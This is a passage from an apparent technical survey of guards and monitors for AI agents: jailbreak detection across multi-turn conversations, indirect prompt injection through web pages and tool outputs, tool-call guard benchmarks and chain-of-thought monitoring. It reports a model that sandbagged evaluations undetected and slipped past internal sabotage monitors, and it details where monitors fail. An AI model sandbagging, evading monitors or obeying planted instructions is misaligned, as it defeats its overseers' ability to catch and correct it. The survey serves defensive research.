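The researchers slid a fixed-size window along the user's messages, scored the text in each window, and kept the highest score. With a window of one message, the detector still checked every user message but never scored two together. The researchers tested it on 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and, for comparison, 2,000 real chatbot conversations of similar length from the WildChat collection. They also tested 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, an automated method of gradual escalation, and repeated the test of the human-written attacks with gradients from a second model. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

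| Attacks and model | 1 message | 3 messages | 7 messages | All user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.736 | 0.738 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.316 |
| Human-written, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.555 | 0.591 |

On Llama, detection of the human-written attacks got steadily worse as the window widened, even in long conversations. In conversations with at least seven user messages, scoring all the messages together instead of singly lowered the AUC from 0.862 to 0.741. Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, meaning that harmful text is harder to detect when it is a small share of a long input. But on Qwen, scoring all the messages together worked best, although no setting worked well. Both tests used the same conversations, so whether a wider window hurts detection depends on the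 model as well as the text.

### Why the results conflict

The two studies differ in what the extra messages contained. In Qiu and Li's dataset, a cipher and the instructions that use it can be in separate messages, so joining the messages reconstructs the request. The human-written attacks seem more often to have had one message that came close to the harmful goal, with the other messages adding a lot of text but little evidence.

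The detectors also learned from different kinds of examples. Qiu and Li trained their encoder on complete prompts from the same dataset as the test, and these resembled the joined messages. The gradient detector compares every input with a direction derived from single unsafe prompts. Sheta and colleagues tried deriving the direction from conversations instead, but this did slightly worse in a small trial with 20 attacks.

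The studies also used different harmless conversations. Sheta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.98 for a three-message window when a language model wrote the harmless conversations, and 0.76 when they were real. The threshold that worked best for the artificial conversations wrongly flagged 91% of the real ones. JDPI's harmless conversations came from a dataset built for jailbreak research, so its false positive rate in ordinary use could be quite different from 22%.

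Neither detector received the guarded model's replies, which matters most for the Crescendo attacks. The AUC on these attacks was 0.30, which means they mostly scored lower than ordinary conversations. According to Sheta and colleagues, the user's messages in these attacks are mostly neutral, formal questions, and the unsafe material usually appears in the replies. Ordinary users look more suspicious because their messages are more emotional and provocative. Adding more user messages cannot make up for the missing replies.

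Longer histories help when they contain the missing fact and the guard can use it. Both conditions held for the 35 phone actions, but often neither held for the gradient detector, so its results are weak evidence for withholding history from other guards. Guards vary widely in how well they use a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.695 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard on a set of human-written conversations.

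### Rescoring the whole conversation

The most direct remedy is to give the guard the whole conversation again after every new message. Anthropic's exchange classifier works this way and uses a cache to avoid processing old text twice. The guard then sees all the earlier turns of the conversation, but it still has to recognize when a series of harmless steps becomes dangerous.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well sixteen general-purpose language models could decide when to stop an agent. Each model monitored 1,139 agent trajectories step by step, with the full history so far. The researchers had marked the first sign of risk in each trajectory and the point after which the harm would be irreversible. A stop counted as perfect if it came between these two points and the model named the right type of risk. The best model, GPT-4o, managed this in 40.7% of cases.

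The most common mistake was stopping before the first sign of risk, which the models did in 46.6% of trajectories on average. They stopped too late in only 0.4%, but this is weak evidence of good timing, because every trajectory contained a hazard and a monitor that stopped every agent immediately would never be late. Many models were reacting to alarming words. When the researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's stops moved from too early to the right period. None of the sixteen models is among the strongest of late 2026, and newer models may time their stops better.

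### Encoding messages separately and combining them

Rereading everything also takes a lot of computation, because a standard language model relates every token to every other token. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by splitting it into two stages. An encoder processes each user or model message separately and summarizes it as a list of numbers. A smaller network then relates the summaries to one another, using the order of the messages and who wrote each one. It can also go back to individual words in any message.

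For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, processing them as one text requires 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons between tokens in each layer of the model. Processing the messages separately requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. The second stage adds little because it works with 24 summaries and one extra item for the whole conversation.

The detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks in a test set of 14,038 conversations and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The detector had an advantage in this comparison because Hu and colleagues had trained it on almost 99,000 conversations with similar types of attack.

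Their other comparisons show that a guard's performance depends heavily on how it combines the messages. When they replaced the second stage with a plain average of the summaries, the share of jailbreaks caught fell to 75.6%. An average ignores the order of the messages and weights them all equally, so a few revealing messages have little effect among many ordinary ones. The researchers also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which caught 36.2% of the jailbreaks when it received only the last four messages. When it assessed the full conversation from three angles and took a majority vote, it caught 37.0%, with nearly the same false positive rate. The prompts differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier messages, but seeing the full conversation evidently did little to help a model without the right training.

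The hierarchical detector can also miss earlier context, because it keeps only the latest 24 messages and about the first 256 tokens of each. The longest conversation in the test set had 102 messages. If the setup for an attack comes early in a conversation of that length, the detector doesn't receive it, just as a guard with no history wouldn't.

### Keeping a running record

A guard can also keep a short record of what matters and discard the rest, as MobileGrail does. The record stays short however long the task is, but the guard has to select what to keep before it processes the later turns that determine what it will need.

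The format of the record also affects how well the guard works. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the separate lists of authorized and unauthorized items with a free-form summary, the guard judged 18 of the 35 pairs correctly instead of 22. That difference is small, but a larger test showed a clearer one. The share of violations that the guard blocked in time fell from 82.8% to 77.6%. Separate lists also protect the record from planted instructions. If an instruction planted on a web page got into the list of things the user had authorized, the guard would rely on it at every later step.

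*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds a trained component to the guarded model. Before each action, the component compresses the history into an internal representation and feeds it to the model, which can then end a harmful task. Attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time, compared with about 20% to 34% for the strongest competing defence. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses someone else's model through an online service can't add it. It also provides no independent check, because it works by changing the guarded model's own behaviour.

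### Memory across sessions and accounts

These remedies all cover only a single conversation or task. To catch a task that someone spreads over several chats, a service has to keep a record of each user's earlier requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares two ways of doing this. One keeps a user's most recent requests, which works well when most of an attacker's requests are harmful. The other keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they are, so harmless requests in between do not push them out. But a single-message guard scores the requests, and the pieces of a well-disguised task may not score high enough to be kept.

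Both methods assume that the service can trace all the requests to one person. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for related requests from different accounts. It scores each request and groups it with similar ones. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together. Most requests never triggered this review, so about 99% of traffic had almost no added delay.

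In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for a standard monitor with the same false positive rate. Both wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 in a stream of 27,200, which is a lot of refusals for a product. With only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks but had somewhat more false positives. Real services have far more harmless traffic than either simulation, and the monitor's advantage narrows as that traffic grows.

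Grouping similar requests can suggest that accounts are working together, but can't confirm it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a service can't link accounts, it can't tell from records of requests alone whether they are pooling their answers. If three accounts each ask the book club's chatbot one question about the murderer, the records look the same whether the accounts belong to three curious readers or to one. Stricter identity checks would help tell these cases apart, but users would lose some privacy and find the service harder to access.

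Storing the text is easier than searching it. If a service kept 30 requests of 2,000 characters for each of 100 million users, it would need about 6 terabytes. Comparing every new request with every old one would be too slow for live traffic, so Brown and colleagues' monitor compares each request with a summary of each group.

The harm to privacy is probably greater. A store of each user's most suspicious requests would also hold those that innocent people may least want kept, such as questions about drugs, illness or self-harm. A service that links accounts would also learn which ones belong to the same person, even when that person had good reasons to keep them separate.

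A guard and its memory can stay on the user's own device, so that no screen has to leave it. A compressed version of MobileGrail runs on a phone and needs 3.67 gibibytes of working memory. It typically takes 4.7 seconds to check an action, slightly faster than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which runs in the cloud and receives every screen. But the phone version blocked only 71.4% of violations in time, compared with 95.5% for Gemini, and interrupted about twice as many harmless tasks as Gemini did.

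## Guards that miss tool outputs and retrieved documents

In an indirect prompt injection, the attack is in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. The user's messages are harmless, so a guard that reads only those messages can't detect the attack, even if it reads all of them.

### From a web page to an action

In the museum example, the user asks an agent to look up the Friday opening time and email it to Ana. Suppose someone has added a line to the museum's page telling any AI agent that reads it to send a payroll file to an outside address. The agent fetches the page, treats the added line as part of its task and proposes an email with the file attached. It then emails Ana the opening time and tells the user the job is done.

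| Point in the trace | What a guard there receives | What it could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | A harmless errand | Nothing, because the attack has not yet entered the trace |
| The web page | The opening time and the planted instruction | Text that tells an agent what to do, on a page meant for visitors |
| The proposed email | A payroll file and an outside address | A sensitive attachment and, if the guard also has the request, an email that the user never asked for |
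| The final report | A message that Ana has the opening time | Nothing, if the agent leaves out the other email |

A guard on tool outputs can stop an attack before the model reads the page, but it has to judge the text without knowing what the agent will do with it. Manuals, recipes and work emails are full of instructions, and even harmless retrieved documents can confuse a guard. A guard on actions has better evidence, because by then the agent has either followed the planted instruction or ignored it, but it needs to see the user's request as well as the action. Seeing the page too would show the guard what prompted the action, but would also expose it to the planted instruction. For this reason, some designers withhold tool outputs from the guard, and others isolate untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions.

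In retrieval-augmented generation there may be no action to check, because the harm can appear directly in the model's reply. In 2025 Microsoft fixed such a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot disclose internal information once it retrieved the email.

Matsuzaki demonstrates the effect of a guard's position in *Securing AI agents*, a post on the blog of Datadog, which sells a guard for agents. A user asked an agent to summarize a software bug report that contained an instruction to fetch a secret key. Datadog's guard passed the user's request and the first tool call, then flagged the report, the call for the key, the key itself and the final answer. The six checks added more than ten seconds in total. The test was a single staged attack on the seller's own product, so it illustrates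 where evidence appears but gives little indication of how reliably a guard would find it.

Some developers can't put a guard where they want it. According to Matsuzaki, Amazon's managed service for agents runs the agent's loop and passes the developer's code only the details of the current tool call. A guard in that code can filter what the tool returns, but it can't compare the call with the user's request.

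### Agents that obey and agents that don't

The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026 contains 6,219 traces. The agent obeys a planted instruction in some traces and ignores it in others, so a guard can't get a perfect score just by spotting the planted text.

Of these, 2,828 concern injections. They begin with recordings from AgentDojo, a test environment that gives agents 97 everyday tasks in office software, banking, travel and Slack. AgentDojo also plants instructions in the data that the tools return. The researchers cut each recording at or just after the tool output with the planted instruction, and Gemma 4 wrote the rest. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 of the traces. In the other 947, it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task.

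The remaining traces concern decomposition attacks. They include 582 harmful tasks split into smaller requests, 582 versions of these with harmless requests mixed in, and 583 harmless multi-step tasks. The last 1,644 are copies of harmful traces in which the agent refuses partway through.

The study compared monitors that received different parts of the trace and answered different questions about it. The table gives the AUC of six of them, all running on Gemma 4.

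| What the monitor reads | What it has to judge | AUC on split tasks | AUC on injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The full history | The overall intention of the tasks | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The full history | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| The user's first message and quotes from the full history | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 0.953 | 0.990 |
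| User messages and tool outputs | Whether the tasks have a malicious goal | 0.945 | 0.511 |
| User messages, tool outputs and the agent's messages | The agent's latest action | 0.911 | 0.852 |

History helped the monitor detect injections when it had to judge the action. At a false positive rate of at most 10%, the monitor with the full history caught 99.7% of the injections, while the one that saw only the current message caught 81.5%. An email to an outside address looks much more suspicious when the monitor can see that the request never mentioned one.

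### Two ways to score near chance

The two monitors with an AUC just above 0.5 failed for different reasons. One read only user messages and tool outputs, which are nearly the same up to the planted instruction whether or not the agent goes on to obey it. Later tool outputs can differ, for instance when an email program confirms that it has sent a file. But the benchmark ranks each trace by the monitor's highest score at any point, so a high score for the planted instruction will usually determine the trace's rank in both cases. This is close to the case where a guard sees the same content in harmful and harmless traces, which limits its AUC to 0.5.

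Better prompts did not solve the problem. Pramod and colleagues kept this view and tried nine prompts that other researchers had written to catch split tasks. Some included worked examples, and some told the monitor to reason step by step. On injections, their AUCs on Gemma 4 ranged from 0.50 to 0.59. When Pramod's team added the agent's messages to the simplest prompt and told the monitor to judge the latest action, its AUC rose from 0.511 to 0.852 on Gemma 4 and from 0.617 to 0.987 on Qwen3.6. They changed the view and the question together, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

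The monitor with an AUC of 0.521 had the full history, but it was prompted to assess the tasks as a whole, and a planted instruction is malicious even if the agent ignores it. The monitor gave 63% of the harmless traces the highest possible score, so any threshold that flagged anything would have flagged at least those traces.

The monitors also differed in when they ran. The one that judged intentions scored every message, including the tool output with the planted instruction. The agent had not yet reacted to that output, so even a perfect monitor could not have determined whether it would obey, and a later low score could not cancel a high one. The monitor that judged actions scored only the agent's messages. The rise from 0.521 to 0.985 may therefore be partly due to the timing, as well as to what each monitor was asked to judge.

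The traces with refusals suggest that the question a monitor is asked has its own effect on the scores. When the agent refused the first harmful step of a split task, the monitor that judged intentions gave the refusal an average of 9.3 out of 10, while the monitor that judged actions gave the same messages 1.0, the lowest possible score. A refusal that mentions fraud is good evidence both that the user intended fraud and that the agent is behaving well.

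Using larger models did not solve the problem either. In one family of Qwen models, the AUC for judging actions in injection traces rose from 0.81 at 2 billion parameters to 0.98 at 27 billion. The AUC for judging intentions was 0.71 for the smallest model and between 0.58 and 0.61 for the three larger ones.

### Split tasks and the timing of a flag

Judging intentions worked best on split tasks, where the requests do share a malicious aim. On all nine models that Pramod and colleagues tested with both monitors, the monitor that judged intentions from the full history had an AUC 0.033 to 0.089 higher than the one that saw only the current message. A prompt that works best against one attack can therefore be useless against another.

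AUC does not measure whether a flag comes at a useful moment, so the researchers also marked a harm window in each trace. The window starts when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends with the tool call that carries out the attacker's final goal. In one 72-message trace, it starts when the agent agrees to send a phishing email and ends 43 messages later, when the agent sends out stolen financial data. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

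For injections, the window is usually two messages long, the agent's announcement and its tool call. The monitor that judged actions from the full history placed its first flag in the window in 94.9% of harmful injection traces, but in only 43.3% on split tasks. The best monitor on split tasks by this measure, which worked from quotes, reached 49.5%. The monitor that judged intentions had the highest AUC on split tasks, but its first flag fell in the window in only 16.6% of them.

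Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and many of them would still be useful. The monitor that judged intentions often flagged the user's request one message before the agent took it up. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its result rose from 16.6% to 41.0%. They also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparations that the labels don't yet count as harm, such as drafting a phishing email before committing to send it. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and only one was a plain mistake.

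The results also look better than they would in use because the researchers picked the thresholds on the same harmless traces they used for the test. When they set the thresholds on separate traces, the share of well-timed flags on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average for Gemma 4.

The monitors also raised many flags when no harm followed. On most models, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of traces in which the agent went on to refuse the first harmful step, at thresholds that allowed 10% false positives on ordinary traffic. These users' requests were building towards something harmful, so an operator might still want to know about them, but the flags would prevent no harm and would take up reviewers' time.

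The injection results are probably optimistic because of how the researchers made the traces. When an agent obeyed a planted instruction, its next message had to name the target, such as the outside address, or state that it was following the instruction. The researchers regenerated 426 traces to meet this rule. A real agent might make the tool call without announcing it, which would be harder to detect, especially for a monitor that sees only the current message. All the planted instructions also used one type of attack, in which the instruction is disguised as a message from the user.

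A single model wrote the continuations and simulated the tool outputs, so the traces may contain patterns that real ones lack. Another model marked where harm began in the split tasks, and when a third model repeated this for 40 traces, it chose the same message in 27. The traces are also fixed, so an attacker can't respond to the monitor. When a model reworded traces to avoid detection, it succeeded in at most 5 of 40 cases per test. An attacker who could change the agent's actions as well as the wording would have more options.

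### A guard for every tool call

General-purpose models can judge an agent's actions with the right prompt, but developers can also train a smaller guard for the job. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, define the task as a function that runs before each tool call:

*y*ₜ = *f*(*a*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *u*, *T*)

Here *a*ₜ is the action the agent proposes at step *t*, along with the reasoning it wrote for that step, and *u* is the user's request. *T* describes the available tools. The history *H*ₜ = {(*a*₀, *o*₀), …, (*a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)} contains each earlier action and its output *o*. The verdict *y*ₜ is safe, controversial or unsafe.

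In the museum example, *a*ₜ is the email with the payroll file, *u* is the request for an opening time, and *H*ₜ contains the web page with the planted instruction.

The researchers assembled TS-Bench, a collection of labelled tool calls, and used part of it to train a 7-billion-parameter guard called TS-Guard. Each training example has three labels: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is linked to an injection, and how safe the action is. TS-Guard predicts all three and learns by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. The reward is

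*r* = 1 − ⅓*e*₁ − ⅓*e*₂ − ⅓*e*₃

where each *e* is 1 if the guard got the corresponding label wrong and 0 if it got it right. The second label teaches the guard to distinguish an action that follows a planted instruction from one that merely comes after it. Training with all three labels produced fewer false positives than training with the safety label alone.

The AgentDojo part of the test contains 1,220 tool calls, of which 352 are unsafe. The false positive rates in the table were calculated from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report.

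| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.9% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.7% | 1.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62.2% | 55.7% |
| TS-Guard | 89.5% | 7.4% | 91.7% |

Qwen3Guard caught 6 of the 352 unsafe calls, and its overall accuracy was slightly lower than the 71.1% a guard would get by allowing every call.

If "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe, GPT-4o catches every unsafe call but also flags most of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues suggest that many models treat an injection anywhere in the history as enough reason to reject an action. But if controversial verdicts count as safe, GPT-4o still catches 99.1% of the unsafe calls, and its false positive rate falls to 20.9%. TS-Guard's recall falls to 52.8%, because it rated many unsafe calls as controversial. Much of the difference between the two guards therefore depends on how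 the operator treats controversial verdicts.

The researchers also used TS-Guard to protect a live agent running on GPT-4o. Without a guard, 56.2% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 26.9% of the users' tasks while under attack. Stopping the agent whenever the guard flagged a problem cut successful attacks to about 1%, but task completion fell to 20.8%. When the agent instead received the guard's explanation and continued, attacks succeeded about as rarely and completion rose to 42.8%. The user's request is still harmless after an injection, so there is usually a safe way to finish it.

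### Training on two endings to the same history

TS-Guard's training labels connect actions to injections, but its examples do not systematically pair a safe and an unsafe action after the same history. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds training data with such pairs. Its software generates a trace with an unsafe action, keeps everything before that action and generates two safe endings. In one the agent declines the risky step, and in the other it recognizes the danger and finishes the task another way. The software also generates a separate harmless trace that uses the same tools.

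A guard can't learn these examples by looking for planted text, because the safe endings follow the same text, and it can't rely on tool names either. The resulting guard, StepGuard, has 4 billion parameters and receives the same kinds of input as TS-Guard. It reports separately whether the trace contains a source of risk and whether the agent's behaviour is unsafe. In the museum example, if the agent ignored the planted instruction and emailed Ana the opening time, the instruction would still be a source of risk, but the email would be safe.

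On the AgentDojo calls from TS-Bench, StepGuard was 95.7% accurate, compared with 91.7% for TS-Guard and 93.9% for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. GPT-4o's 55.7% therefore understates what newer general-purpose models can do. A trained guard's remaining advantage is mostly its size, since a model with 4 billion parameters is small enough to run before every tool call.

Zheng and colleagues also tested StepGuard on live agents in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, another test environment. Averaged over the two, it reduced the attack success rate by 77.3% and lowered task completion by 2.8 percentage points. But 9.3% of attacks still succeeded in AgentDyn, compared with 1.2% in AgentDojo, so good results in one environment may not carry over to another. A third test, AgentHarm, uses harmful user requests instead of injections. There, StepGuard reduced the agent's score on harmful tasks from 22.8 to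 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

### Missing input or a missing category

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard missed most of the unsafe AgentDojo calls, even though Mou and colleagues gave both guards the user's request, the earlier actions and tool outputs, the proposed action and the tool descriptions. With the same kinds of input from AgentHarm, where the user's request was itself harmful, Llama Guard 3 caught 81.3% of the unsafe or controversial calls and Qwen3Guard caught 85.0%.

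This difference probably arises because these guards look for categories of harmful content, such as violence. A harmful request often fits one of these categories, but an email with an ordinary attachment fits none of them, even if the user never asked for it.

Pramod and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer guards. Llama Guard 4's AUC was 0.913 on split tasks and 0.803 on injections, and Qwen3Guard's was 0.897 and 0.634. At a false positive rate of at most 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 49% of the injections and Qwen3Guard caught 24%. The researchers explain that none of the guards' categories describes an agent acting on an instruction its user never gave. Replacing Llama Guard 4's categories with the benchmark's own list of policies improved its AUC slightly on split tasks but made no difference on injections.

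The same guards may also never receive the tool outputs. Qwen3Guard's template drops tool messages, and Llama Guard 4's returns an error unless user and assistant messages alternate. The researchers avoided both problems by putting labeled tool outputs in user messages. Giving each message its own turn instead changed the AUC by at most 0.019, so the format doesn't explain the poor results. But a developer who sent Qwen3Guard an ordinary agent trace would get a verdict based on the conversation without its tool outputs, and no warning that they were missing.

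A developer can test for the two problems separately. One test is to plant an instruction in a tool output and check whether the guard's score changes. If it doesn't, the text may not be reaching the guard. The other is to keep the tool output fixed and compare the guard's scores for an agent that obeys the instruction and one that refuses. If the scores are the same, the guard may not be receiving the agent's action, or it may be scoring something else. Adding a category for injections won't help a guard that never receives the tool outputs, and a guard that checks only for violent content will gain little from receiving them.

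Some dangers in the environment involve no planted instruction. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser that also holds the history of other sites. Deleting everything would complete the task but also destroy records the user wanted to keep. The request and the action both look reasonable, and the danger depends on what else is stored on the computer.

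The researchers tested guards on 324 actions by agents that operate a computer. Each guard received the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labelled the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best one, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time. On the 58 actions from tasks with hidden dangers like the browser history, no guard had an average F1 above 0.48 across the three labels. People had labelled the actions using the same information, so the guards erred at least partly because they failed to use what they had.

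As a guard, Gemini also made little difference over whole tasks. An unguarded agent finished 28 of 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the guard, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted two others, one of which had ended safely without the guard.

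## Guards that cannot see the model's reasoning

Many models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they reply or act. A guard can receive every message, tool call and tool output and still lack this trace. Some guards do read it. Others instead read the numbers that the model computes as it runs.

### What the reasoning adds

Suppose the museum agent is about to obey the planted instruction and first has to open the folder with the payroll file. Opening a folder is usually harmless, so a guard that sees only this tool call has little reason to block it. If the agent's reasoning mentions the web page's request for the file, a guard that can read the reasoning can tell what the step is for and where the instruction came from before anything leaves the computer. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), when models fall for prompt injections, their reasoning often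 makes this explicit.

Reasoning can also contain harmful material that the reply leaves out. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked how to get a banned item past airport security. The model refused, but its reasoning had already described ways to hide the item. This seems to be common. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found the reasoning is often less safe than the final answer.

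A guard that checks only the reply will pass such a refusal. This is a mistake if the application displays the reasoning, because the user then gets the harmful material anyway. If nobody outside the company can read the reasoning, blocking the reply would only replace one refusal with another.

### Who can read it

The company that runs a model can let its own guards see the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that read the full record of the model's work inside the company, including its reasoning. A similar system covers all external use in which the model calls tools.

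Developers often give outsiders less access to a model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that developers withhold raw reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. Some outsiders receive only summaries. Exceptions include METR, a non-profit evaluator that received raw reasoning from several developers for a pilot risk assessment.

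A business that builds an agent on a closed model may be unable to pass the model's reasoning to a guard. If it runs a downloadable model on its own computers instead, it has all the text the model writes, including its reasoning.

### How well guards judge reasoning

Most guards were trained on prompts and replies, so they may judge reasoning poorly even when they receive it. Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. The prompts cover nine risk categories and ten attack strategies. Four models answered them: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, and a version of each edited to suppress refusals. This produced 5,000 usable sets of prompt, reasoning and reply.

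Three stronger models labelled each reasoning trace and each reply as safe or unsafe and quoted the words that supported the label. The majority decided the label, and a quotation counted only if it appeared word for word in the text. People reviewed the items that had no usable quotation. In the final labels, 46% of the reasoning traces and 45% of the replies were unsafe.

Each of 18 guards then judged the prompt alone, the prompt with the reasoning, and the prompt with the reply. The table gives the average F1 and the scores of six of the guards.

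| Guard | Prompt | Reasoning | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |

Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts, worse on replies and worst on reasoning. WildGuard lost 27 points between prompts and reasoning, but YuFeng-XGuard lost only 4, so a guard of similar size can learn to handle reasoning. Even YuFeng-XGuard missed 13.7% of the unsafe reasoning and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the safe reasoning. When attacks encoded the prompt, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 for reasoning fell to 38.9%, and PolyGuard's fell to 15.3%.

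Only four of the guards explain their verdicts. Wu and colleagues compared the words in these explanations with the quoted evidence, using a score that would be 100% for a perfect match. The highest score on any part was 14.9%, for YuFeng-XGuard on reasoning. Explanations score low if they are long or use different words from the evidence. For example, a 100-word explanation that includes all of a 10-word evidence passage scores only 2 × 10 / (100 + 10), or 18%. So the guards rarely quote the right passage concisely, but they may have found it and described it in their own words.

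TRACE measures whether guards can judge reasoning. It doesn't show whether reasoning helps them judge a reply or an action, because no guard received the reasoning and the reply together.

### AlignmentCheck

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's open-source set of guards for agents. One of them, AlignmentCheck, reads an agent's reasoning to help judge its behaviour. It is a language model prompted with a few worked examples. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, the guard compares the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated goal and flags any departure from that goal.

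In the museum example, AlignmentCheck could flag the sentence in which the agent takes on the payroll errand. The errand does not have to fit a category of harmful content, because the guard only checks whether it differs from what the user asked for. This check works less well when the user's request is vague.

*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in Meta's own dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. On AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall as a whole, including a second guard that screens incoming text, reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7%. Neither result measures how well AlignmentCheck would work without seeing the model's reasoning. Chennabasappa and colleagues described AlignmentCheck as still experimental, although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

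### Monitors with and without the reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses 13 evaluations in 24 environments to compare monitors that received only the model's reasoning, only its actions and final outputs, or everything. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the reasoning than with only the actions and outputs. Letting the monitor think for longer also helped more when it could read the reasoning.

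Some of these tests strongly favour monitors that can read the model's reasoning. In one type, the researchers change something in the model's surroundings, and the monitor has to work out whether the change affected the model's behaviour. For example, a model may give the same answer whether it used a hint or solved the problem, and a monitor that receives only the answer can't tell which happened. An agent that emails a payroll file leaves much more evidence in its actions, so access to its reasoning may help the monitor less.

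OpenAI also tried asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they received the model's reasoning about the question than when they received only its answer. The models' reasoning revealed more than their answers to the user.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse with actions alone, this time in models that run the same layers several times for each token. In some examples, the reasoning stated how the model had used a cue, but the final answer left this out. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the pattern, which did not appear consistently.

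Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish comparisons of monitoring with and without access to the model's reasoning. But the companies use different tasks and measures, so the results don't show which company's models produce the reasoning most useful to a guard.

The advantage of reading a model's reasoning may also be shrinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding significantly lower monitorability even with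 the full context. Forkast, a news site, reports that monitoring Astra's actions alone worked better than it had for Sol, which would further narrow the gap with monitoring that includes the reasoning.

These results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned in other tests, but a monitor also raises fewer flags when it finds less evidence, so the flag count alone doesn't show that Astra is better aligned.

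### Why reasoning can mislead a guard

A model's written reasoning may be incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring coverage, or whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. If a model does a task without writing out any steps, a guard has none to read. According to Davies and Bearman, the set of tasks Astra can complete this way has grown greatly. Models also sometimes write in a compressed style that people struggle to follow. OpenAI added plain-language interpretations when it published the reasoning of some misbehaving agents.

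Reasoning text that looks complete can still be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this happens and a test for each. A model may settle on an answer first and write a justification afterwards. To test for this, researchers add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. A model may also need the extra computation it gets from writing more tokens, while the words describe something else. Researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer gets worse as expected. Finally, a model could hide information in its choice of words. If so, rewording the text without changing its meaning should make the model do worse. OpenAI has seen no evidence of such hidden messages in Astra's reasoning.

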